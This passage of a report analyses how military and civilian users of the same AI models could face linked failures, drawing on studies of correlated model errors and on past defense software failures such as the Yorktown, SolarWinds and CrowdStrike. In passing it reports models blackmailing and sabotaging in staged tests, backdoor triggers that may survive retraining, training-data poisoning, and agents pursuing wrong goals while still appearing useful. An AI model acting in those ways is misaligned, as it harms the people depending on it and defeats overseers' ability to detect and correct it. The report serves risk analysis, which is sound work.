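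On these figures, changing the setting made a more than hundredfold difference at OpenAI, while changing the model made about a sevenfold difference at AISI. Both numbers are uncertain and they come from different tests, so they don't prove that the setting generally matters more. They do suggest that military and civilian users of the same weights could encounter faults at very different rates, and that either group could have the higher rate. They also suggest that a department that switches suppliers but keeps the same permissions, instructions and monitoring may have changed the less important factor.

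## How far one shared model links military and civilian failures

Soldiers and civilians may not face the same danger of losing control of a model, even if they run the same one. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with earlier targets of arms control, goes so far as to call military and civilian AI "identical technologies with different deployment contexts", and argues that no treaty could restrict one and allow the other. It contrasts AI with uranium, where inspectors can tell the two uses apart because power stations use low-enriched uranium and bombs need highly enriched uranium.

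### The argument that the distinction dissolves

Applied to loss of control, the argument goes like this:

1. Military and civilian users run the same model.
2. That model may have a fault, learned in training, that can lead to loss of control.
3. Every copy of the model has the fault.
4. The fault is as likely to lead to loss of control in one setting as in the other.
5. Therefore military and civilian users face one risk, not two.

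Military and civilian users of unmodified Llama run the same model, as users of Claude 3 apparently did in 2024. Nobody has confirmed that the products on GenAI.mil use the same models as their civilian versions, and Claude Gov has had further training.

Models can have dangerous faults, but researchers planted most of the known ones or searched hard for them, so their experiments don't show how often developers release models with such faults.

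Exact copies of a model have identical faults, but variants may not. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested whether AI systems with shared components tend to treat the same people badly. Sharing training data reliably had this effect. Sharing a foundation model (a general model that developers adapt to many tasks) gave mixed results, depending on how it was adapted. The study covered unfair decisions rather than runaway agents, but it is a reason not to assume that a shared base model always leads to shared failures.

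The weakest claim is that the model is equally likely to misbehave in both settings. OpenAI's preliminary experiment suggested that the same model may misbehave far more often in one setting than in another, and the phrase "different deployment contexts" already allows for this. The difference may not help a treaty inspector, who can't see inside either system, but it matters a lot to anyone trying to keep control of an agent.

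The argument supports the claim that one fault could cause failures in both military and civilian settings, but it doesn't show that there is only one risk.

### The case for keeping military models separate

Some critics accept that shared models link military and civilian failures, and want to remove that link. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker concluded in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that it may be necessary to insulate military AI and personal data from commercial models.

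Commercial models learn from personal data that companies have scraped from the web or bought from brokers, and the same data can help an army, or its enemy, identify and track people. An adversary can study a commercial model through its public service and sometimes extract training data or copy its behavior without obtaining the weights. A military model built on the same base may be open to the same attacks. The adversary could also plant examples in the web pages that developers train on, or take a job rating a model's answers and rate them dishonestly. Military engineers normally have to trace every component of a critical system to its source, which no one can do for a model trained on much of the web.

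A planted backdoor would be a fault in the weights, so this argument bears on loss of control, but only indirectly. Khlaaf and colleagues also concede that models built only for the military would still be inaccurate and leak training data. They cite research that attacks can transfer between all existing foundation models, and if that is right, a separate military model would be vulnerable too. They therefore recommend only that governments assess whether military-only models are feasible, and whether they would be more accurate and protect secrets better.

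A separate model might even be more likely to have an undetected fault. Its developers could control the training data more closely, but far fewer people would use it and report problems.

Khlaaf and West (2025) warn in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the lack of separation between military and commercial models lets attackers reach military systems through the commercial supply chain, which could lead to unlawful targeting and a loss of human control. They also share the view that safety depends on the setting, and they compare models to aircraft. Aviation regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements and have no general test for vehicles.

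*Mind the Gap* seems to have received no direct published reply, but *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes a different remedy. Prompted by the Anthropic dispute, it argues that the state should own the software that sets policy, routes requests, keeps logs and authorizes actions, and treat each supplier's model as a replaceable part. This would be much cheaper than training a military model from scratch. It would not fix faults in the weights, but it could make them easier to contain.

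### What sharing changes, in numbers

A common-cause failure is the failure of several systems from one shared defect or event. Engineers often protect a machine by installing a spare part, such as a second pump, because two pumps rarely wear out on the same day. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this reasoning doesn't apply directly to software. Software fails because of design flaws, and two copies have the same flaws from the start.

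A simple model shows what this means for two settings. It is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. For each setting, over one year:

risk = q × t × c

The risk in each setting is q × t × c, where q is the chance that a release has an undetected fault, t is the chance that the setting triggers such a fault, and c is the chance that people then fail to contain it. In this example, q is 0.02 in both settings, while t × c is 0.1 in the military setting and 0.3 in the civilian one, perhaps because the civilian customer gives its agents broader permissions. The military risk is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, and the civilian risk is 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006.

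If the military and civilian settings use independent models, each model needs its own fault for both settings to fail in the same year, and the probability is 0.002 × 0.006 = 0.000012. If they share a model, one fault can cause both failures, and the probability is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0006, which is 50 times higher.

A variant falls somewhere in between. Suppose it inherits a fault from the civilian model with probability r, and otherwise has the usual chance q of having one. If the civilian model has a fault, the chance that the variant does too is

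r + (1 − r)q

If a military system and a civilian system each have a 2% chance of failing, and their failures have a correlation of r = 0.7, the chance that one fails when the other does is 70.6%. A joint failure is then about 35 times as likely as with independent models. Even with r = 0.1, it would be about six times as likely. Nobody has published a value of r for any government model.

| | Independent models | Variant (r = 0.7) | Same model |
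|---|---|---|---|
| Military failure | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Civilian failure | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Both fail | 0.000012 | 0.00042 | 0.0006 |
| Military failure, given a civilian failure | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.1 |

Sharing one model makes military and civilian failures happen together more often. Each setting's own risk stays the same, as does the expected number of failures, at 0.008 a year. The chance of at least one failure therefore falls slightly, from about 0.0080 to 0.0074.

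Sharing a model also changes what military and civilian users can learn from each other's failures. If a fault in the weights causes a civilian failure, the military should raise its estimate of its own risk from 0.002 to 0.1. With independent models, the estimate shouldn't change. This holds only for faults in the weights, so the military would learn very little about its own copy if a civilian company lost control of an agent because someone had given it the wrong password.

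Whether clustering matters depends on which kind of risk people are worried about. Khlaaf and West describe an old distinction in safety engineering between individual risk, the yearly chance that a given person dies, and societal risk, the chance of one event that kills many people. In those terms, sharing a model does not change individual risk but can increase societal risk. Two failures in the same week could be much worse than two ten years apart if, for example, the army was supposed to deliver supplies while the civilian hospital system was down.

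The figure of 50 is a poor guide to the size of the risk because it is 1 divided by q, which grows as faults become rarer. If only one release in 1,000 had a fault, sharing would make a joint failure 1,000 times as likely, but the joint risk would fall to 0.00003.

The calculation also assumes that a shared fault is triggered separately in each setting. But a particular date, a news event or a poisoned web page might trigger it in both at once. In the extreme case, where every military failure coincides with a civilian one, the risk of both failing together would be 0.002, about 167 times the figure for independent models.

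### Whether several suppliers restore independence

If one shared model makes joint failure more likely, buying from several companies can reduce that risk, but only if their models have different faults. GenAI.mil already offers products from three companies.

#### Separate programmers, same mistakes

One way to make a critical program more reliable is to have several teams write it separately, run all the versions and take a majority vote. This method assumes that the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Students at two universities wrote the versions, each working alone from the same specification.

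In a million random tests, six of the programs never failed, and all but four succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and these shared faults appeared at both universities, since some parts of a problem are hard for nearly everyone. For instance, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

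Supporters of majority voting criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misrepresenting it. The original claim covered only one small program, and Knight and Leveson said voting might still help, though less than the theory predicted.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave AI agents the same specification and collected 48 working programs from five coding tools, including tools from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, against about 115 expected. Many agents made the same geometry mistake, drawing the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Among pairs of programs that both had failures, 65% of those from the same tool failed on exactly the same tests,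 as did 55% of those from different tools.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Most of those 419 failures probably came from two of the three programs making the same mistake, which voting can't correct.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across twelve models and 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs written by a mix of models raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, the share was below 30%.

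#### Different companies, similar errors

Language models also give similar wrong answers on tasks other than coding. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had been choosing among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

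Having the same developer raised agreement between two models by only 2.2 percentage points on the first set and 6.6 on the second. Accuracy mattered more. On the first set, two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often. A department that buys the best model from each of several companies may therefore be buying models whose remaining mistakes are unusually similar.

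Models from different companies can also be more closely related than they appear. A model from Google and one from the startup Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that in simulated financial markets, having the same provider did not predict correlated failure, and two strong models from different companies failed together more than two weak ones from the same company. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some correlation would appear even among forecasters with nothing in common, because when something unexpected happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

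A buyer can still do better than choosing a second supplier at random. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how different 38 models were by compressing pairs of their answers together. Texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed as one file. The researchers then compared the models' mistakes on ten unrelated sets of questions. After correction for chance, correlated failure was 48% lower among the most different pairs than among the most similar, though it did not disappear. The result suggests that a department should choose its second supplier by testing the models against each other rather than by company name.

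Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded others, it overrated weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it made the same mistake. Even a monitor from a different supplier could miss an agent's mistakes if it makes the same ones.

#### From wrong answers to loss of control

All of this evidence is about mistakes in code, quizzes and predictions. None of the studies measured whether models from different companies would escape human control together, and the evidence on related behavior is mixed. Models differed widely in the staged sabotage tests, which suggests that a second supplier might help more against such behavior than against ordinary errors. But in the blackmail tests, models from several companies misbehaved in the same way.

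It would be very hard to determine by testing whether two models fail independently. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently when failures are extremely rare. In the invented example above, two independent models would fail in the same year about once in 83,000 years. A department that claimed its models were independent would be relying largely on an assumption.

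A second supplier can still keep work going during an outage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, notes that most application developers keep a backup ready with another provider. But a backup can't recall an order that a faulty agent has already sent.

#### Monoculture without a disaster

Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that it can do harm even without a major failure. In their model of two firms choosing job candidates, a shared algorithm may be more accurate than each firm's own judgment, yet the firms together may hire worse people because both overlook the same good ones.

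They stressed that this doesn't always happen, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. Kim and colleagues' simulations also gave mixed results. When 20 firms each used a language model to pick the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, even if the firms used different models. Random selection would have left about 0.3% without an interview. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, however, and when all the firms used one model, the applicants who got jobs tended to get ones they preferred.

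If every office in an intelligence service uses the same model to sort reports, they may all miss the same warning, and their agreement will look like confirmation. That would be an ordinary error, but it could keep people from noticing that they were losing control of something else. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes research showing that, for many tasks, models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individual cases. Offices should therefore be able to use somewhat different models without giving up accuracy, which may reduce the danger.

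### Early warning from civilian use

Civilian users may run into a fault first, which gives the military a chance to fix its copy. The formula leaves out this benefit of sharing.

Rare faults show up much sooner in a model that many civilians use than in one that only the military uses. If a fault appears in one conversation out of a million, a tester who tries 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a public service with 100 million conversations will produce about 100 examples.

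In the invented example, suppose that civilian use exposes half of all faults early enough for the military to act. The military risk then falls from 0.002 to 0.001. If the warning works equally well in the cases where the civilian copy fails, the joint risk falls from 0.0006 to 0.0003, which is still 25 times the figure for independent models. On these numbers, sharing is worthwhile for the military unless a joint failure does much more damage than two separate ones. The extra damage would have to be about three and a half times the damage of a military failure.

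The benefit disappears if the warning doesn't arrive. Civilian use is unlikely to reveal a fault with a purely military trigger, such as classification markings. Civilian safeguards can also hide a fault, because if a classifier blocks a dangerous exchange, nobody learns what the model would have done next. Claude Gov's monitor, by contrast, would let the exchange continue. People may also be slow to understand what they see, as OpenAI's staff were with the Hugging Face break-in. Even after a fault is corrected, the correction doesn't help a copy on a classified network until the department installs it.

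Civilian experience is also a limited guide to military conditions. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on military systems built around software, warns that technology proven in civilian use isn't automatically ready for defense, where people may be trying to disrupt it. But it notes that energy grids, water systems and transport networks increasingly face attacks like those on military command systems. Years of use in a power company's control room are therefore a better test of a model's readiness for military use than drafting letters.

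Wide civilian use can also make the military copy less safe. Anyone can look for weaknesses in a public model, and an attacker who finds one may keep it secret and try it on the military copy. This raises t for the military in the formula and could cancel some or all of the benefit of early warning. Which effect is larger depends on whether honest users or attackers tend to find faults first, and on how quickly honest users' reports reach the people who run the military copy.

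Military failures are likely to give civilian users less warning than civilian failures give military users. Civilian incidents often become public, but the details of a failure on a classified network may stay secret. A hospital that runs the same model might never hear about the failure.

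## Commercial software in US defense systems since 1994 and how reliably it worked

The military and civilians shared software long before they shared AI models. Since the 1990s, the Defense Department has bought many of its operating systems, network tools and security programs from the companies that supply banks and airlines. Companies sell these commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) products on the general market, and the military uses them with little or no change. Some have failed badly, and the history of those failures is now much longer than that of failures in military AI.

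### Why the Pentagon turned to commercial products

By the early 1990s the Defense Department had its own rules for almost everything it bought. The White House's *New Ways of Doing Business* counts 31,000 specifications and standards, which set out in detail how suppliers had to make and test each item. Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996) blames them for $300 hammers and 700-page contracts for chocolate-chip cookies. Defense Secretary William Perry thought the rules had also cut defense suppliers off from the rest of American business. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Perry Begins Overhaul of Defense Procurement*, he said the military was paying more, waiting longer and getting older technology as a result.

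On June 29, 1994, Perry reversed the policy. In his memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Specifications & Standards* (1994), he told the armed services to specify what a product had to do and leave the detailed design to the supplier. A program could use a military specification only as a last resort and with a waiver. Perry also wanted the government to test and inspect less and suppliers to rely more on their own process controls. He made an exception for the Navy's nuclear propulsion plants, whose director kept the power to set their standards.

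The memorandum covered purchases in general, not software specifically. In another memorandum from 1994, the department told staff to use commercial software whenever it met the requirements. If they had to write their own, they were to use Ada, a programming language the department had commissioned for military systems. Bassman reposted this second memorandum to an internet newsgroup in *Use of Ada*.

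In 1994 Congress wrote a preference for commercial products into law. The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act requires agencies to check what is on the market before they have something built, and to write their requirements so that commercial products can compete. Courts can enforce these duties. In 2016 Palantir won a lawsuit against the Army, which had planned to pay for a new intelligence data system without properly considering whether an existing product would do. In 2024 Claude became available on classified networks through Palantir's platform.

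The Trump administration renewed the push to buy commercial technology in 2025. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made contracting methods intended for commercial technology the default for buying software, and in April Trump signed an executive order directing the Defense Department to prefer commercial products. The $200 million awards to AI developers followed in the summer.

Officials forecast large savings in 1994, but their estimates varied. The Los Angeles Times reported that they hoped to save billions of dollars a year, while Government Executive later put the figure at close to $1 billion. There was also reason to doubt that the reform would happen at all. *Acquisition Reform* (1994), a report by GAO, which audits the government for Congress, noted that the Defense Department had been trying to rely less on military specifications for more than 20 years, with only modest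 success.

### What the buyer gains and gives up

The most obvious advantage of commercial software is its lower price. If a program costs $50 million to write, a customer who commissions it pays the full amount, but 10,000 customers who share the cost pay $5,000 each. Commercial software is also available immediately, and the supplier has a reason to keep improving it because other customers would otherwise leave. These advantages are even greater for frontier models, because they cost so much to develop.

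In return, the buyer usually gives up the source code, the text that programmers write and can inspect for mistakes. The supplier also decides when to issue a new version and when to stop repairing the old one, and a warship may stay in service much longer than a version of Windows. In 2015 the US Navy agreed to pay Microsoft about $9 million to keep patching Windows XP and other products that the company no longer supported for the public.

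The third loss is design for military conditions. Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek (1998), in *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*, explain that a product made for offices may not handle unexpected input well because its maker has little reason to prevent crashes. A crash on a desktop computer does little harm, and the user can usually work around it.

### The USS Yorktown, 1997

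The best-known failure of the period happened on the USS Yorktown, a Navy cruiser. In 1996 the Navy began using the ship to test Smart Ship, a project to run ships with fewer sailors by using commercial computers. Windows NT ran the programs that steered the ship, monitored its engines and handled damage control. According to Route Fifty's *Software glitches leave Navy Smart Ship dead in the water* (1998), the computers let the Navy cut the crew by 10% and save more than $2.8 million a year.

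On September 21, 1997, off the coast of Virginia, a ship's engineering system failed to show that a fuel valve was closed. A petty officer tried to correct this by typing a zero into the database, and the program tried to divide by zero. The database overflowed and brought down all 27 terminals on the engineering network. The crew lost control of the engines, and the ship stopped.

People disagreed even about how long the failure lasted. The Atlantic Fleet said the ship was stationary for about two hours and 45 minutes and then sailed to port under its own power. Anthony DiGiorgio, a civilian engineer who serviced ships for the fleet, said that a tug had to tow it in and that repairs took two days. The ship's commanding officer backed the fleet's account.

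#### Windows or the application

DiGiorgio blamed Windows NT. Ron Redman, a senior engineer in the program responsible for the cruisers, did not blame NT for that failure, but he said it had caused numerous others aboard the Yorktown and that he would have chosen Unix, an older family of operating systems, to control machinery. He attributed the choice of NT to political pressure.

The Navy blamed human error, which is a weak explanation because sailors will sometimes type a wrong number and a ship should be able to survive it. CAE, the Canadian company that made the engineering program, gave a better explanation. Its marketing manager said in Route Fifty's *Control-system designers say newer version could have prevented LAN crash* (1998) that NT had played no part. The Yorktown had an early version of CAE's program without the checks that would have rejected the zero. The ship's former commander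 confirmed that the Navy had deliberately left the checks out until the wiring was complete. CAE had also installed the system in eight months, when such a job normally took about three years, and the system went to sea without the usual formal testing and certification.

CAE had an interest in selling newer versions, but its account fits later tests. *Robustness testing of the Microsoft Win32 API* (Shelton, Koopman and Devale, 2000) reports more than two million tests on six versions of Windows and on Linux. Windows 95, 98 and CE crashed completely in some tests, but Windows NT never did. Programs that ran on NT were much more fragile. *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of Windows NT Applications* (Forrester and Miller) found that random input that a mouse and keyboard could produce crashed 21% of the programs tested and froze another 24%.

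The missing check was therefore probably the immediate cause. But it doesn't explain why one bad number disabled every terminal, which an outside network engineer told Route Fifty he found baffling. DiGiorgio's criticism is stronger on this point. He said the ship's programs shared data with little to stop an error from spreading, and the Yorktown had no backup system. Redman said future ships would have one.

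The Yorktown is also a less clear example of COTS failure than its fame suggests. Its computers and operating system were commercial, but CAE had first developed the engineering program under a Navy contract, and the program's control code was in Ada.

In March 1997 the Navy's operational testers found no major deficiencies in the system and recommended it for other ships. Two days before the failure, the fleet's surface force reported that the Yorktown met all its mission requirements. In October the commander in chief of the Atlantic Fleet approved a final project report that did not mention the failure.

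#### What happened to Smart Ship

The program later had trouble fitting new commercial equipment into old ships. Walsh (2001), in *Navy postmortem tries to pinpoint what went wrong with the 'Smart Ship'*, reports that the contractor Litton planned to install its system on the first cruiser in nine weeks but took 70. The ship's captain repeatedly reported hardware failures, late training manuals and basic faults in the software's design. Litton evidently learned from the first installation, as the second ship took 20 weeks, but the Navy and Litton cut the contract short in early 2001.

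The Navy then reduced the number of powerful workstations and went back to the ships' old copper data cable in place of at least one fiber-optic network, because the ships did not send enough data to need fiber. The price of a commercial product had been a poor guide to the cost of making it work with the engines, valves and wiring already on board.

### Testing commercial operating systems with bad input

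In the late 1990s, DARPA paid a group at Carnegie Mellon University to measure how well commercial software handles bad input. The project, Ballista, sent operating systems large numbers of awkward values and recorded the failures. Dizard (1998), in *DARPA project probes COTS software testing and hardening*, reports that the researchers chose systems with the POSIX interface because designers of space and military systems used it widely. POSIX is a standard set of functions that programs use for tasks such as opening files and handling text.

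Kropp and colleagues built the tests from the types of data that each function accepts. The function that reads a file, for example, needs a file, a place in memory to put the contents, and a length. They had 13 test values for the first, 15 for the second and 16 for the third, including zero and the largest possible whole number. Trying every combination gives

13 × 15 × 16 = 3,120 tests

for this function alone. The researchers did not have to know the right answer to any of these tests. They counted a failure when the function crashed or hung, and a program could check for both automatically.

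The researchers calculated the percentage of failed tests for each function and averaged those percentages, because functions that need more data produce far more tests and would have too much weight in a simple count of failures. On AIX, IBM's version of Unix, 18% of all tests failed, but the average failure rate per function was 10%.

| Operating system | Functions with at least one failure | Average failure rate | Whole system crashed |
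|---|---|---|---|
| AIX 4.1 | 42% | 10.0% | No |
| LynxOS 2.4.0 | 49% | 11.9% | Yes |
| Linux 2.0.18 | 45% | 12.5% | No |
| Irix 6.2 | 42% | 12.6% | Yes |
| HP-UX B.10.20 | 51% | 13.1% | Yes |
| SunOS 5.5 | 45% | 14.6% | No |
| Digital Unix 4.0 | 53% | 15.1% | No |
| NetBSD 1.3 | 54% | 16.4% | No |
| FreeBSD 2.2.5 | 56% | 20.3% | No |
| QNX 4.24 | 63% | 22.7% | No |

A product's intended market did not reliably predict how well it handled bad input. LynxOS and QNX were made for controlling machinery, where a crash can be dangerous, but one crashed completely and the other had the highest failure rate.

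The researchers deliberately chose awkward values, and they warn that these percentages don't predict failure rates in normal use, so a ship running AIX would not necessarily fail one time in ten. A well-designed system can also catch a bad value before it reaches a weak function.

In a later round of tests, reported in *The exception handling effectiveness of POSIX operating systems*, Koopman and DeVale (2000) found that a single function call could crash five of 15 systems. In 6 to 19% of tests, depending on the system, the function accepted a bad value and gave no sign of an error. Such silent errors are harder for a crew to notice than a crash, and they can pass into the next calculation.

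The researchers proposed a "wrapper", a small program that blocks dangerous input before it reaches the commercial product. The buyer could add one without the source code or the maker's help, but it would protect only against known faults.

### One supplier with thousands of customers

The Yorktown's failure affected one ship, but by the 2020s civilian and military organizations were connected to the same suppliers through the internet, so one company's mistake could affect thousands of them within hours.

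#### SolarWinds, 2020

Many federal agencies managed their networks with Orion, a program made by the Texas company SolarWinds. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds and hid malicious code in Orion's updates. According to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), customers could download these updates from late March to early June 2020. The code did nothing for about two weeks after installation, to avoid detection. It then collected information about its surroundings and contacted the attackers, who decided which victims to pursue. A cybersecurity firm found the first evidence of the campaign in November.

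SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tainted update and that the attackers broke into fewer than 100. Nine federal agencies were among the victims. The second figure is much smaller because the attackers wanted intelligence and picked their targets accordingly. GAO noted that their access would have let them do far more destructive things.

Much less is public about the effect on defense. A GAO official told Federal News Network that the Defense Department had not declared the attack a "major" incident, a formal category that agencies must report to Congress. This is only weak evidence that little happened, because GAO had reviewed how agencies coordinated their response and had not examined the damage in depth at any of them. In separate work, GAO also found that the department did not have complete data on the cyber incidents its staff reported.

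#### Microsoft Exchange Online, 2023

In 2021, hackers linked to China exploited flaws in Exchange Server, Microsoft email software that customers run on their own machines. In a separate attack in 2023, a Chinese group targeted Exchange Online, which Microsoft runs for its customers. The group had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge the authentication tokens that give access to mailboxes. It read email at the State and Commerce departments, including the commerce secretary's.

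Customers could not have prevented this intrusion by installing a patch, because the key and the service both belonged to Microsoft. State Department staff discovered the intrusion when they noticed unusual activity in their logs. A federal review board concluded in 2024 that the intrusion had been preventable and that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key. State and Commerce are civilian agencies, and apparently no comparable breach of Defense Department mailboxes has become public.

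#### CrowdStrike, 2024

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. No attacker was involved. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), its program expected 20 inputs, but the update supplied 21. When the program looked for the extra input, it read memory it should not have, and the computer crashed.

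The mismatch had existed since February without causing trouble. Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* quotes the company's explanation. In testing and in the first updates, the 21st field had contained a wildcard, which accepts any value, so the program never read the field and the tests missed the fault. The July update was the first to put a specific value there.

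The crash affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to a Microsoft figure repeated in CHDS's *CrowdStrike Outage*. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to systems. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but this did not fix computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by July 29, ten days after the crash.

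The 2024 CrowdStrike outage disrupted some civilian parts of the US government. The Social Security Administration closed its local offices, as Federal News Network reported. The Defense Department seems to have escaped disruption. General Charles Q. Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that day, on the basis of early reports, that he knew of "no impact on DoD operations", according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Chiefs Chairman says DoD operations not affected by widespread CrowdStrike ‘glitch’* (2024).

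The Defense Department has not explained why it escaped the CrowdStrike outage. The military was a customer, since CrowdStrike had claimed a year earlier to protect some of the department's most critical assets. But the Defense Health Agency did not use the software, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD ‘monitoring’ networks in wake of CrowdStrike outage*, and other parts of the department may not have either. The department declined to discuss the state of its networks, so the public might not know if a few of its machines did crash.

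### Whether custom software did better

Purpose-built software has failed just as badly. In February 1991, a Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. A tiny rounding error in the Patriot's clock had grown with every hour the system ran. The designers had expected crews to run the system for only a few hours at a time, but this battery had been running for more than 100. Engineers had already written a fix, which arrived the day after the attack.

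The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in 1996, failed for a similar reason. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4 and wasn't suited to Ariane 5's different flight conditions. One guidance unit shut down when a number was too large for the software to handle, and the backup unit failed in the same way because it ran the same software.

Commercial software has also had successes, though people rarely write reports about software that works. Even the Yorktown kept its computers after 1997 and sailed with a smaller crew. CAE said that navies in Canada, Germany and several other countries were using or planning to use newer versions of its program. For decades, the Defense Department has used commercial office software and operating systems for routine work.

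None of this shows whether commercial or custom software is more reliable, and there appear to be no like-for-like data. A fair comparison would need two programs doing the same job under the same conditions, with a record of every failure and every hour of use. The military seldom buys both a commercial and a custom version of the same software. *Toward More Effective Testing for High Assurance Systems* (Hecht, Hecht and Wallace) notes that one project produces too few failures to learn much from, and recommends pooling data from many projects. Famous accidents can't replace such data, because they don't show how much software of each kind was running without trouble.

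### Causes that recur

The accidents are more useful as evidence of how software fails than of how often. Three causes come up repeatedly.

| Incident | Use outside design conditions | Update the buyer did not control | One supplier in many systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 1991 | Yes; ran for days instead of hours | No; the correction came too late | No |
| Ariane 5, 1996 | Yes; written for another rocket | No | No, but both guidance units had the same software |
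| Yorktown, 1997 | Yes; a trial version on a working ship | No; the version was old | No, but all the terminals shared data |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Exchange Online, 2023 | No | No, but Microsoft ran the whole service | Yes |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Only in that the update had one field too many | Yes | Yes |

The systems that controlled machinery failed mainly because people used them in conditions their makers had not planned for, whether the software was custom or commercial. Problems with updates and shared suppliers appear in the later cases and are more specific to commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) products, because a single fault in a shared product can disrupt military and civilian customers at the same time.

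### Which causes carry over to AI models

#### Use outside design conditions

This cause also applies to AI, where it is harder to guard against. CrowdStrike's engineers could have written down that their program accepts 20 fields and then checked every update against that number. Nobody can write such a rule for a language model, which accepts any text. The coin-collecting agent's developers had no list of conditions showing that it would fail if someone moved the coin.

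Models handle misspelled, incomplete or oddly arranged input better than older programs do. A model reading the Yorktown's valve records might have flagged the zero, but it might also have substituted a plausible number without reporting the change.

A Ballista test would miss that kind of failure. Almost any frontier model would pass a test that only checks for crashes and hangs, since it responds to nonsense with fluent text. Its errors are more like the silent ones that Koopman and DeVale found, which a tester can catch only by knowing the right answer. A tester can know the date of a delivery, but it is much harder to know which of 200 intelligence reports is the most important, since two experienced analysts might disagree. No document gives the correct response to everything a person might ask, so nobody can test a model against a complete specification.

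Testers can still check parts of a model's behavior. The rule "never send an order without an officer's approval" is as clear as "don't crash", and testers can use a log to see whether an agent has broken it. An interlock can also enforce the rule, much as Ballista's wrappers were meant to block dangerous input. Such rules are easier to write for an agent's actions than for its advice, so a buyer can be more confident that an agent has not moved any trucks than that its summary of road conditions is sound.

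#### Updates the buyer does not control

How much this cause applies to a frontier model depends on who runs it. An overnight update can't break an installed copy of Claude Gov, but the copy may go out of date, as the Yorktown's program did. When the developer runs part of the service, the risk is closer to the one CrowdStrike's customers faced. For example, if OpenAI sent a bad update to its classifiers on classified networks, the classifiers could block legitimate work or let through something dangerous.

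Developers also find it harder to know what an update to a model has changed. Programmers who fix ordinary software can usually identify the lines they changed and focus their tests on the functions that depend on them. Further training can change a model's behavior in unrelated areas, as the insecure-code experiments showed. After its outage, CrowdStrike said that this particular failure was "now incapable of recurring". An AI developer can show that a fault has become rarer in tests but can't honestly promise that it is gone.

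Malicious updates raise the same difficulty. Once investigators knew about the SolarWinds attack, they could find the hostile code in a particular file and tell agencies which versions to disconnect. If an attacker trained a hidden trigger into a model's weights, investigators would have no separate piece of code to find and delete. The sleeper-agent experiments suggest that retraining might not remove the trigger.

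#### One supplier in many systems

This cause applies most directly to AI, but the usual remedy, a second supplier, may work less well. When a CrowdStrike error crashed computers in July 2024, computers with a rival security program kept running because its code was different and did not contain the error. Rival AI models are more likely than rival security programs to make the same mistakes.

A shared model might also fail less visibly than a shared security program. People whose computers crashed knew within minutes, and the Yorktown's crew knew the engines had stopped. SolarWinds is a more worrying precedent, because the affected programs kept working normally for months while also giving attackers access. An agent that pursues the wrong goal could also keep producing useful work, so its users would have little reason to switch it off.

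## Testing a model before military use and correcting it afterwards

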